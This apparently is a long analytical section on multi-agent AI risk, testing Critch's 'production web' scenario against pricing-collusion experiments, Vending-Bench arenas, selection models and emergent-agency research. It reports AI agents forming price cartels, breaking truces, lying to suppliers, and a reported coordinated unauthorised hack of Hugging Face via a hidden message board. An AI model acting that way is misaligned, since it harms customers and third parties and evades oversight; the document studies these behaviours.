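When the 2025 report appeared, only a few studies had looked at collusion between language models. Several more followed in 2025 and 2026, many of them based on a design by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reuses this design without changing its prompts. Two models each run a firm and choose a price, then see the results and write down plans and insights for the next period. They cannot talk to each other, so any collusion has to develop through prices. In the original experiments, prices could rise above the competitive level.

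More competitors usually make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two models that took future profits into account raised prices by 22%, three by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. Two short-sighted models did not collude. Collusion also broke down when a language model competed with a Q-learning program, an older type of algorithm that learns by trial and error, because the program could not interpret the model's cooperative pricing.

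These results suggest that tacit price-fixing would be fragile in an economy as large as the production web. Variants of one algorithm run the companies, which might help them understand each other, but many firms compete to sell the management software and many more use it. The danger in step 2 is more robust to competition. In Armstrong and colleagues' race to build powerful AI, extra teams make a disaster more likely, whereas extra sellers in the pricing experiments mostly push prices back down. The many rivals in Critch's story should therefore make conflict more likely and collusion less likely.

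*Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a pilot experiment that comes close to testing agent-agnosticism. GPT-6-Luna ran both firms in five markets for 30 periods, with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.93. Collusion, defined as both firms charging between $1.70 and about $2.32 in at least two periods, formed in three markets. The researchers then continued each of these three markets for ten more periods under each of three conditions. Both firms charged prices in the collusive range in all 30 periods when the researchers kept both agents, in 9 of 30 when they replaced one with a fresh copy, and in 1 of 30 when they replaced both.

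So this collusion depended on particular firms with a shared history, whereas a RAAP should not depend on particular agents. Yet customers gained nothing when the collusion ended, because the fresh firms started near the highest price they had been shown, above what a monopolist would charge. Prices had been that high all along in the two markets where collusion never formed. Five markets are too few for firm conclusions, but they show that replacing the agents can end the collusion without ending the harm to customers.

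Other experiments use a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found more collusion when sellers could message each other, and more with GPT-4.1 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure could still coordinate prices while being watched. *Sticky Collusion* points to a weakness in one such market. If every buyer and seller trades a single lot each hour, no seller gains by undercutting, so nothing pulls prices back down.

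Language models may also be poor at finding the competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) compared double auctions among models with those among humans and found that prices converged less well in the models' markets. The paper treats this as a mismatch between the models and the market institution, and considers collusion only one possible cause.

### Cartels of vending machines

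Simulated businesses that run for months are closer to the production web than repeated pricing games are. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its final account balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

A 2026 set of games placed Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes one of their deals. All three models paid $1.50 for a drink. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. This gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the new price, and GPT-5.6 Sol complained to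 the simulated management, which never intervened.

The deal had three features that full automation lacks in the two-firm example: it was an explicit agreement, it came at the customers' expense, and each model could profit by breaking it. The models often broke their agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* counts 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by GPT and one by Kimi across all runs. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors again and suggested that the businesses split the products between them.

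According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, another model, Claude Fable 5, planned to make a competitor depend on it as a wholesale supplier so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This looks like an ordinary supply contract, like those that connect companies in the production web, but it is suspect because the buyer and the seller also compete for the same customers. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

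Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but that none of the three newer models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. All three newer models still lied to suppliers. Hammond and colleagues warned only that collusion may get worse as models become more capable, so one improved generation does not refute them. But the improvement suggests that a particular model's training matters as well as its general ability.

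Andon Labs also lets models start real businesses in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Eight of the companies it lists, including a printer of funeral programmes and a Christmas service called Santa Picked Up, had each made between zero and four sales and lost between $18 and $503. These businesses are far from a self-sufficient economy. The simulations are also far from one, because they track the prices of sellers of similar goods and include no group of companies that survive on each other's orders. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether AI agents will form cartels than about whether step 3 is a cartel.

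### Who counts as a player

Whether a broken price agreement is a success or a failure depends on whose interests we count. When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its partners, the three businesses together lost profit they could have kept. If we count only the businesses, the result is off the Pareto frontier and has the same structure as the owners' dilemma. Hammond and colleagues would not call it conflict, because we want sellers in a market to compete for the benefit of customers, in this case the tourists, who now pay a cent less.

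The production web's classification depends on who the players are. If they are the human owners, who will need air and water later, the race to automate is conflict. If they are the companies' software and its output, the race produces no conflict. It is then collusion only if someone outside objects and mutually profitable trade counts as the wrong kind of cooperation. If collusion must also involve restraint of competition, the race in this second case fits none of the failure modes, though the report's risk factors may still apply.

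Considering all the humans involved does not settle every case, because they disagree. Owners in the prisoner's dilemma could escape it through a binding agreement to keep people in charge of both firms. To their customers, who would otherwise get cheaper goods, this may look like two rivals agreeing to hold back a cost-saving technology, and competition law generally restricts such agreements. The same contract could therefore resolve the conflict between the owners and count as collusion against their customers.

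The clearest collusion in any of the stories is the pact in version 1d to divide the planet into three sectors. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, one of the three DAOs is expanding faster than the others when they agree to the pact. It might have taken more by continuing the race, so the agreement involves restraint. The pact resembles the market division in Lin and colleagues' two-product experiment. The DAOs do not consult the humans living in the three sectors, who eventually die.

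From the humans' point of view, the agreement among the three DAOs is collusion. Critch writes that the DAOs make it "to avoid conflict", and between them it works, though not perfectly. Some conflict in the report's sense remains, because all three could build more factories with the resources they put into fortifications if they could trust one another.

This complicates Critch's remedy of more cooperative ways of interacting. The remedy is right for owners in a prisoner's dilemma. But companies that care only about output already get what they want from each other, and closer cooperation could make them harder to stop. In that case, the remedy helps people only if they are included in the cooperation and still have something to bargain with.

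## Do selection pressures explain why automated firms win?

If firms care only about output, full automation can suit all of them while ruining the public, and none of the three failure modes describes that outcome. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which depend much less on what the agents want. One of them, selection pressure, covers step 1 well, in which firms adopt management software. It also covers step 2, in which firms that automate less fall behind, but only if selection can act on companies as well as on the AI agents inside them.

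### Which traits persist

Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve by determining which characteristics thrive and which disappear. The most obvious one in today's AI is training. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score on some objective, so behaviour that scores well persists. Selection continues after training, when developers copy some models and retire others, customers switch between models, and regulators ban a few. Hammond and colleagues liken training to the growth of a single organism, and these later choices to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce.

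Competition could select for undesirable dispositions in AI systems if developers keep the systems that beat their rivals, much as evolution plausibly favoured vengefulness, dishonesty and aggression in humans. Models that learn from human data may also pick up bad dispositions, such as people's habit of assuming that one side's gain in a negotiation must be the other's loss. Agents that exploit each other's weaknesses can push each other to acquire undesirable capabilities. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which agents playing hide and seek learned to use tools and to coordinate.

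All of this has counterparts in the production web. In step 1, competing technology companies sell variants of the management assistant, and managers keep the ones that raise profits. In Critch and Russell's version, the software learns its goals by imitating business leaders. In the fast version from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, most DAOs find within a week that better bargaining software would earn them more, so they acquire computing power to develop it.

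### Competition without selection

In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues warn that selection pressures are not the same as competitive pressures, which can exist even where adaptation is impossible. A price war between two ferry companies with identical boats on leases that neither can escape would put both under severe competitive pressure, but no trait would spread, because the companies don't differ and can't change. Conversely, a developer that withdraws every model that fails a safety test exerts selection pressure, even if the models never compete.

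A firm adapts when it replaces its managers with software, but an industry can adapt even if no firm in it changes, because automated firms grow and the others shrink. *AI and Evolution*, a summary of an argument about natural selection and AI, mentions both routes: businesses imitate successful rivals, and unsuccessful businesses disappear.

Critch does not separate the two kinds of pressure. Near the end of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he writes of competitive pressures "selecting for agents (companies, DAOs, etc.)" that produce things more quickly. In the 2025 report's terms, his control loop combines competitive pressure with selection among firms and ways of producing things.

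Distinguishing competitive pressure from differences between firms suggests an alternative to Critch's proposal to reduce the pressure. A law could require every firm to keep human managers. Firms would compete as hard as before, but selection could not favour firms without human managers because there would be none. In version 1c, the law would work only until some other country decided to attract automated firms.

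### Good software in a dangerous firm

Hammond and colleagues say their section on selection is mainly about how individual agents behave in multi-agent settings. Their section on emergent agency covers goals and capabilities that exist only in a group. Their definition of selection is broad enough to include companies, but their examples are about the traits of AI agents.

Suppose that every copy of the management assistant is honest, obedient and even-tempered. A firm that uses it to make decisions overnight will still win orders from a rival that waits for a manager to return from holiday. The ability to run without people spreads, and this trait belongs to the firm rather than the assistant. The assistant has no undesirable disposition for a safety test to find.

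Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents against varied partners and training them in environments that reward cooperation. Both could improve the software in step 1 but would do little to help the slower firm. They also recommend evolutionary game theory and simulations of selection, which work equally well when the units are firms.

### How a small advantage adds up

A replicator model, a standard tool in evolutionary theory, can illustrate the effect of selection among firms. Here the model divides all firms into automated and human-run ones, and *p* is the automated firms' share of total output. Their odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.

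Now suppose that automated firms grow 10% faster than the rest, in the sense that their output is multiplied by a factor 1.1 times as large in each period. If human-run firms stand still, automated ones grow by 10%. If human-run firms grow by 2%, automated ones grow by 12.2%. In both cases the odds are 1.1 times as high after each period, so

odds after *t* periods = starting odds × 1.1ᵗ.

Automated firms reach half of output when the odds equal 1. If they start at 1%, this requires 1.1ᵗ = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 periods. They have 9% of output after 24 periods and 91% after 72.

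To compare remedies, suppose that ten equal firms produce the first 1%.

| What changes at the start | Periods until automated firms have half of output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 |
| One of the ten automated firms closes | 49 |
| Nine of the ten close | 72 |
| The growth advantage falls from 10% to 5% | 94 |
| The growth advantage falls to 2% | 232 |
| The growth advantage falls to 1% | 462 |

Closing one firm delays the result by about one period, because the other nine make up the loss by growing. Even closing nine delays it less than halving the advantage does. This supports Critch's suspicion that shutting down a particular company might not stop the process. Repeated closures, however, amount to a change in the growth rate. A regulator who removed one-eleventh of automated output in every period would hold the odds constant, since 1.1 × 10/11 = 1.

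In the model, the advantage stays the same however common automation becomes, no firm switches groups, and no new firms enter. In Critch's story, human-run firms do switch, and in step 3 automated firms gain more trading partners as their number grows. Both differences would make the halfway point come earlier.

Under frequency-dependent selection, a trait's success depends on how common it is. Hammond and colleagues name this biological concept as one worth applying to AI. This kind of selection could save the human-run firms. If a lone automated firm did worse than its rivals and needed automated partners to do well, a small production web would shrink, and closing a few companies early might end it. This can't happen in Critch's scenario, because automated firms are already ahead in step 2, before the web exists.

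Human-run firms can also fall behind without failing. In the example with growth rates of 2% and 12.2%, they produce more every period even as their share approaches zero. An explanation of why they would disappear has to include a scarce resource that both groups compete for, such as land or energy.

### Firms that can afford to be slow

The model assumes that more efficient firms grow faster. Critch's scenarios make the same assumption, according to a reviewer who otherwise admired *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The reviewer objected that a large part of the economy in the scenarios always can, and does, make the most efficient change, whereas real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers may revolt. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of these factors.

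In the replicator model, this kind of slack shrinks the growth advantage. Suppose automation could give a firm a 10% advantage, but long contracts and loyal customers cancel four-fifths of it. With the remaining 2%, the halfway point comes after 232 periods instead of 48, or 58 years instead of 12 if a period is three months.

The objection is mainly about speed. Any advantage wins eventually if it lasts, but few business conditions last for 58 years, and people would have much longer to notice and react. Customer backlash is a stronger objection than sluggish management because it could turn the advantage into a disadvantage, and automated firms would then lose market share. A defender of the story would presumably reply that the flood of cheap goods makes a boycott expensive for anyone who joins it.

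Hammond and colleagues call the disputed quantity the intensity of selection, which is how quickly agents copy their successful peers, or how quickly users and developers adopt and replace agents. They consider it crucial for predicting outcomes and note that researchers can measure it, though usually only for a specific population and domain. There is therefore no general figure to replace the 10%, and the model shows only how much its results depend on that number.

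### Strategies passed down through ten generations

Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment from Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, as evidence on how AI agents respond to selection. Twelve agents, all running the same language model, play a game in which each starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair may give up part of its resource so that the other receives twice that amount. The roles alternate each round. All the agents get richer if everyone gives, but an agent that keeps its units does better in the short run.

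The agents never meet the same partner twice, so they can't return favours directly and can only reward a good reputation. A donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds the richer half survives. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own. This continues for ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes ran it five times with each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

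Only the Claude agents became reliably richer on average over the generations, and even they failed in two runs out of five. In the failed runs, the first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its resources. In the successful ones it gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold of generosity will inevitably end up with agents who give each other little. The Gemini runs varied, and several rose promisingly before crashing. GPT-4o agents became slightly poorer in all five runs. One of their first-generation strategies opened by donating 20%, and one from the tenth generation opened with 6%.

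Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents became even richer, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and lost heavily.

Hammond and colleagues summarise Vallinder and Hughes's results inaccurately. They give cooperation rates of about 80–90% for Claude and about 70%, then falling, for GPT-4, and they rank Gemini last. The original study measured success by final resources, and GPT-4o came last, not Gemini. The summary is still right that different models developed in different directions under the same selection rule.

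Selection may not be the whole cause, however. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that rewriting strategies might therefore have its own bias towards or against generosity. They also told the agents that the best half would survive, so the agents could plan for this deliberately. Finally, generosity in the game is good for all the players and can't harm anyone outside it, whereas cooperation among production web companies may not be good for us.

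### What the later experiments add

Newer work removes some of these limits. *CoopEval* (2026) mixes different models in one population and lets the better performers gain share. In one simulation, all the models start with equal shares, and the others eventually outcompete three of them, including GPT-4o.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) examines strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games about shared costs and resources. Its simulated users see how well their peers' agents do and copy the successful ones. In large groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games and left everyone badly off. In groups of four, some cooperation survived in two of the games. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, the same kind of friction that the reviewer found missing from Critch's scenarios.

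*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to step 2. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds and differ only in their written instructions. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 per answer, right or wrong. When an agent runs out of money, a new one replaces it and gets a reworded version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

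A wrong answer costs 500 units in one market. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (roughly a short word or part of one) costs 1 unit. The agents don't know these prices, receive no feedback and have no memory, so they cannot scheme.

At the start, agents got 37% of the answers right and used about 310 tokens, losing an average of just over 200 units per round in either market. By the last round, accuracy had risen to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. It had fallen to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, where one surviving set of instructions began "You are a silent calculator". Although neither market rewarded wrong answers, accuracy fell in the second because working through a sum takes tokens and the agents that used many tokens went bankrupt.

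Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without prices, in which they replaced two agents at random each round. Vallinder and Hughes had no such control. Accuracy in this version rose from 38% to 67%, which was not statistically significant but might reflect a bias in the rewording. Both markets still changed accuracy significantly compared with this baseline.

The token market is a good small model of how firms could lose human oversight without anyone intending it. Oversight takes time, just as careful arithmetic takes tokens, and a market that rewards speed will tend to remove it unless it also penalizes mistakes heavily. The comparison is limited because the agents don't trade, negotiate or grow, and they go bankrupt because of a fixed price list rather than a rival's success. The market's rules also matter a lot, since the same model became careful in one market and careless in the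 other.

### Will selection make AI selfish?

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development will meet all three because many developers will build different agents and base new versions on old ones, and users will copy whatever works. Hendrycks also argues that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

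Hendrycks's illustrative story resembles Critch's. Companies check their AI's work carefully at first, then stop after months without a correction. Later they give it bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist lose out to those that don't. This is selection among firms, as in step 2, but Hendrycks adds selection among agents. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so less scrupulous companies will tend to have more effective agents.

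In their section on selection, Hammond and colleagues cite Hendrycks only for the idea that competition can produce agents with bad dispositions. They leave out the part of his argument about firms, which is closer to the production web.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument in its section on evolutionary pressures, gives the example of AI managers that lay off thousands of workers. Critch's management assistant is also selfish by this standard, although it does what its buyers paid for and the workers leave with generous packages. The label is so broad that it gives little indication of whether the software would lie or resist shutdown.

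The main reply to Hendrycks is Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They point out that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders selected for those traits. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a definition of selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. They argue that AI systems are still domesticated because people decide which ones to copy and release. They agree that AIs that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human control, would be a grave danger.

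They also argue that market competition doesn't always make technology less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators demand it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They make a similar argument about nuclear power, but concede that AI is harder to regulate than either because it has many uses and its inner workings are opaque.

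This is a good answer to the claim that selection will make AI agents selfish, but a weaker one to the production web, where the software can stay domesticated throughout steps 1 and 2. Managers choose it for profit, customers choose the cheapest goods, and both get what they select for. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and that markets can produce results nobody intended. Aviation became safer because a crash is visible and ruins the airline. In Critch's story, no comparable event harms a company that removes its last human manager, and the courts look only for harm to consumers. The aviation example therefore supports changing what the market rewards, as do the two arithmetic markets.

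The argument continued in 2026, when Boudry wrote a critical commentary on a paper about "evolvable AI". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who wrote that paper, maintain in *Reply to Boudry* that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. Breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The three also cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between "breeder" settings, which people control, and open "ecosystem" settings useful, but want a measurable test for when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

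The production web begins with humans selecting software, much as breeders select dogs. By the end of step 3, most of the companies have no human workers left, and software may be choosing which software to keep. Boudry and Friederich would not call this blind selection, because an intelligent system could plan its own development, but their reassuring comparison to dog breeding depends on humans doing the selecting.

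## Is the web of companies an agent in its own right?

Once software in the production web chooses and upgrades other software, it is natural to describe the whole web as if it wanted to grow. Hammond and colleagues' risk factor "emergent agency" covers groups that people can usefully describe this way. The web clearly has a capability that none of its companies has, but it is much less clear that it has a goal of its own. Critch advises against treating such processes as agents at all.

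### Termites and moderation bots

Hammond and colleagues call a behaviour emergent if a group of interacting parts exhibits it and no part does so alone. Ten cement makers producing ten times as much cement as one doesn't count, because that is only accumulation.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" divides emergent agency into capabilities and goals, and uses termites to illustrate both. Building a mound is an emergent capability because a colony can do it but a single termite can't. Modelling a single termite as having the goal of building a mound would be unreasonable, but modelling the colony that way could predict its behaviour very well. Capabilities and goals are independent, since a group may pursue a goal it can't achieve.

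They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals to a system only when this helps to predict what it will do, which doesn't require showing that the system has a mind. Their AI example is a group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot is programmed only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together the bots could subtly and systematically shift users' political views. An observer might then predict the group's behaviour better by assuming it was trying to move opinion than by reading every bot's instructions.

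The production web has an emergent capability in this sense. By step 3 it can operate without input from outside companies, which no steel company or robot maker can do alone. Accumulation does not explain this, because adding more steel companies would not produce self-sufficiency. One company in the web also writes upgrades for the software that manages the others. This is a small step towards a possibility that Hammond and colleagues consider more speculative, that a group of AI systems could improve itself even if no single system could.

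Step 4 concerns the individual companies rather than the web they form. Each company's true objective is a network of trained parameters, and an observer who says that the company maximizes production is already following Dennett's rule. The web has no parameters of its own, so engineers who could read every company's objective would still have to work out what the companies do together. Hammond and colleagues warn that methods for finding one model's goals may not work on a group.

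### What Critch's definition leaves open

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch writes that treating RAAPs as agents would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to do so anyway, he offers an informal definition. An agent is a RAAP running on other agents, its hosts, if its boundary with its environment cuts across the hosts' boundaries and it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one host.

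Whether the web meets the first condition depends on where we draw its boundary. In step 5 the companies still have worried human boards. We could draw the boundary around the companies' software, factories and contracts but leave out the boards, which would split every company, or we could draw it around whole companies. By step 6 there may be little difference between these boundaries.

The second condition holds if each industry has several firms. In the replicator model, closing one of ten automated firms delayed the takeover by about one period. But if only one company generated electricity, closing it would stop all the others.

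The definition also assumes an agent and specifies when that agent is a RAAP, without specifying when a process is an agent. Friends walking to a restaurant carry on when one of them stops, but few people would call the walk an agent. If the web meets both conditions, acting on one company won't stop it, but Dennett's question remains open.

Critch prefers to look for control loops outside the entities usually treated as agents. He notes that Turchin and Denkenberger, in a 2018 classification, describe the ascended economy, Alexander's idea of a self-contained network of companies, as non-agentic and "created by market forces".

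### Would a goal help to predict anything?

A model of separate companies, each pursuing its own interests, already predicts that the web will grow and that slow firms will shrink, so saying that the web wants to grow adds nothing. Ascribing a collective goal to the web is worthwhile only if it predicts something that the companies' own interests do not.

Self-preservation is the best candidate for a goal of the web as a whole. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents might come to rely on one another so much that self-preservation becomes a sub-goal of the group, even if no single agent shows it. The companies in the production web rely heavily on one another, and by step 6 the web's facilities are well defended.

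However, mutual reliance can lead companies to protect each other without any collective goal. A steel company that guards its only power station is protecting its own supply. Suppose ten companies depend on one dam, and a flood wall would cost 10 and save each company 2. No company would build it alone, because it would spend 10 to save 2. A single owner of all ten would build it, because the owner would spend 10 to save 20. If the companies built the wall with no agreement to share the cost, we could have predicted it from the idea that the web protects itself, but not from their separate interests. If they signed a contract, ordinary cooperation would explain the wall, or collusion would if people wanted the web to fail.

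*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for single models. It measures goal-directedness by how readily a model uses the abilities it has, because poor performance may only reflect a lack of ability. The ten companies can afford the wall, so the test is whether they build it.

Nothing like this happens in Critch's stories. The DAOs in version 1d even build their defences against each other, so they don't seem to be one agent with one goal.

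Calling the web an agent would still give regulators something to monitor. Hammond and colleagues want tests for whole populations of agents, because several models together might manipulate a person in a way that a single model could not. Similarly, an inspector who tested each company in the production web separately would miss that the web as a whole is self-sufficient.

If the web is only a market, an inspector who searches the companies' messages for a planner will find orders and invoices but no plan. The inspector might then conclude that nothing is wrong while the companies go on using up farmland and water.

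### The missing case study

The section on emergent agency is the only one of the ten risk sections in the 2025 report without a case study. Hammond and colleagues explain in a footnote that examples exist for simple systems, such as a swarm of termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination. They knew of no case that involved advanced agents, such as those based on language models, or that posed an obvious risk. Experiments are also difficult, because running many models is expensive and realistic test environments are hard to build.

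A candidate appeared in July 2026. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) cites counts of about 1,200 agents that communicated and roughly 700 that participated.

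These agents were advanced and the risk was obvious. But a goal is emergent only if the individual members lack it, and agents that discuss a break-in on a message board may each have adopted it as their own goal. The incident is therefore better evidence that large groups of agents can coordinate without permission than that a group can have a goal its members lack.

### Obedient software and the same bad ending

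A group of agents can also fail people without forming a collective agent. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates two causes of such failures. In its model, each principal delegates all decisions to one agent, and the agents then interact. A control problem occurs when an agent fails to act as its principal would like, and a cooperation problem occurs when the agents do badly together.

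In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beachfront, with a penalty of 2 or 3 if both choose the same road. Both take the motorway, because even when shared it scores at least 3, more than the beachfront. Their average score is then below the 4 they would have averaged if one had taken the beachfront.

Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment and capability, which gives four measures between 0 and 1. To compare preferences, they shift and rescale each player's scores so that only the pattern matters. Individual alignment is then

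1 − ½ × (distance between the principal's and the agent's rescaled scores),

which is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total score. It is 1 only if all the agents want the same thing.

Individual capability is the share an agent gets of the score it could attain, given what the other agents do. Collective capability is how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best total score they could reach. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

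The table applies the two alignment measures to the earlier example of two firms choosing whether to automate. It uses straight-line distance, as Sourbut and colleagues do in their experiments.

| | Software shares its owner's preferences | Software maximizes output |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | 1 | 0.40 |
| Collective alignment of the software | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| What the firms do | Both automate | Both automate |
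| Software's scores | 1, 1 (3, 3 was possible) | 5, 5 (the best possible) |
| Owners' scores | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The owners get the same bad result in both cases. When the software is aligned with their preferences, making it more obedient can't help, and the firms have a cooperation problem. When it maximizes output, the owners have a control problem, because the two programs already get the best result they can and wouldn't improve it by cooperating better. Sourbut and colleagues prove a more general version of the first case, showing that even with perfectly aligned and individually capable agents, the only equilibrium can lose almost all of the possible welfare.

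The method has a large gap for the production web because it counts only principals who have an agent. The public has none, so the four measures all omit its losses. Capability is also hard to estimate, because observers need to see the agents act both alone and together, and companies that always operate inside the web would never be seen acting alone. Hammond and colleagues say that methods of this kind require a lot of computation and have not yet been convincingly shown to be useful in practice.

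### When a group behaves like one player

Agents with different preferences can still act as a single agent, so collective alignment is not a test for emergent agency either. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn Dennett's rule into a formal test. They start with a detailed model of the members, then check whether a simpler model, with the group as a single player, still predicts correctly when someone changes the conditions.

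Their first example is a common type of learning algorithm with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the actions that the critic rates highest, and the critic's only objective is to predict rewards accurately. Neither part directly maximizes reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single reward-maximizing agent is a valid model of the pair.

This test needs a safeguard, because anything perfectly achieves a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would change its policy in some circumstances. They prove, under some technical conditions, that a group can be a non-trivial agent only if at least one member would change its policy in response to some change in the rest of the system.

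A control loop like those Critch describes can be reliable without being an agent in this sense. A thermostat reliably controls a room's temperature, but if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold. The proof does not settle whether the production web is an agent, because the companies keep upgrading their software and their policies can change.

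Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed how much the citizens valued pollution, as a tax might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one player. Compared with a forecast of no change, the error was 95% smaller under a voting scheme that maximizes the citizens' total benefit, 89% smaller when the median vote decided, and 9% larger when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. A group can look more or less like an agent depending on how it combines its members' wishes.

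Prices and contracts link the companies in the production web. Jørgensen and colleagues include a market of buyers and sellers among the groups that people might intuitively see as a unified agent, so the web might pass their test even without a planner. Showing that it is useful to call the web an agent would require testing the single-player model against a model of separate firms, which is much harder to beat than a forecast of no change. Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying the test to groups of language models but have not yet done so.

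### Experiments with language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether groups of language models are more than collections of individuals. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each chose a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. They could not communicate, did not know the group's size and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten raise their guess by 5, the total rises by 50, so agents that react identically tend to overshoot in both directions.

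Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information about what happens next that the agents' guesses contain jointly but not individually, and found evidence of it in all three versions of the experiment, each with 200 groups. The evidence depends on pooling the groups, because only about 3.5% of them passed one of the main tests individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

The versions differed more in how well the agents' guesses predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted it reliably only when Riedl gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do. But these groups did not solve the game significantly more often. Riedl had also given every agent the goal of matching the target, so the experiment shows how agents coordinate on a goal they already have, not how a group acquires a new one.

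Other experiments come closer to showing a group reach a result its members did not favour. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents had to agree on one of two words. Depending on the model and the words, a group could strengthen its members' initial preference or agree on the word they disfavoured. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes a similar effect in groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B. Groups that began evenly split consistently moved towards supporting gender self-identification, but a large enough initial majority against it led them to oppose it.

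Both papers call this collective misalignment. They give good reason to test groups as well as individuals, but a group that has agreed on a word is not necessarily pursuing a goal. It would be more like an agent if it worked to restore the agreement after someone disturbed it.

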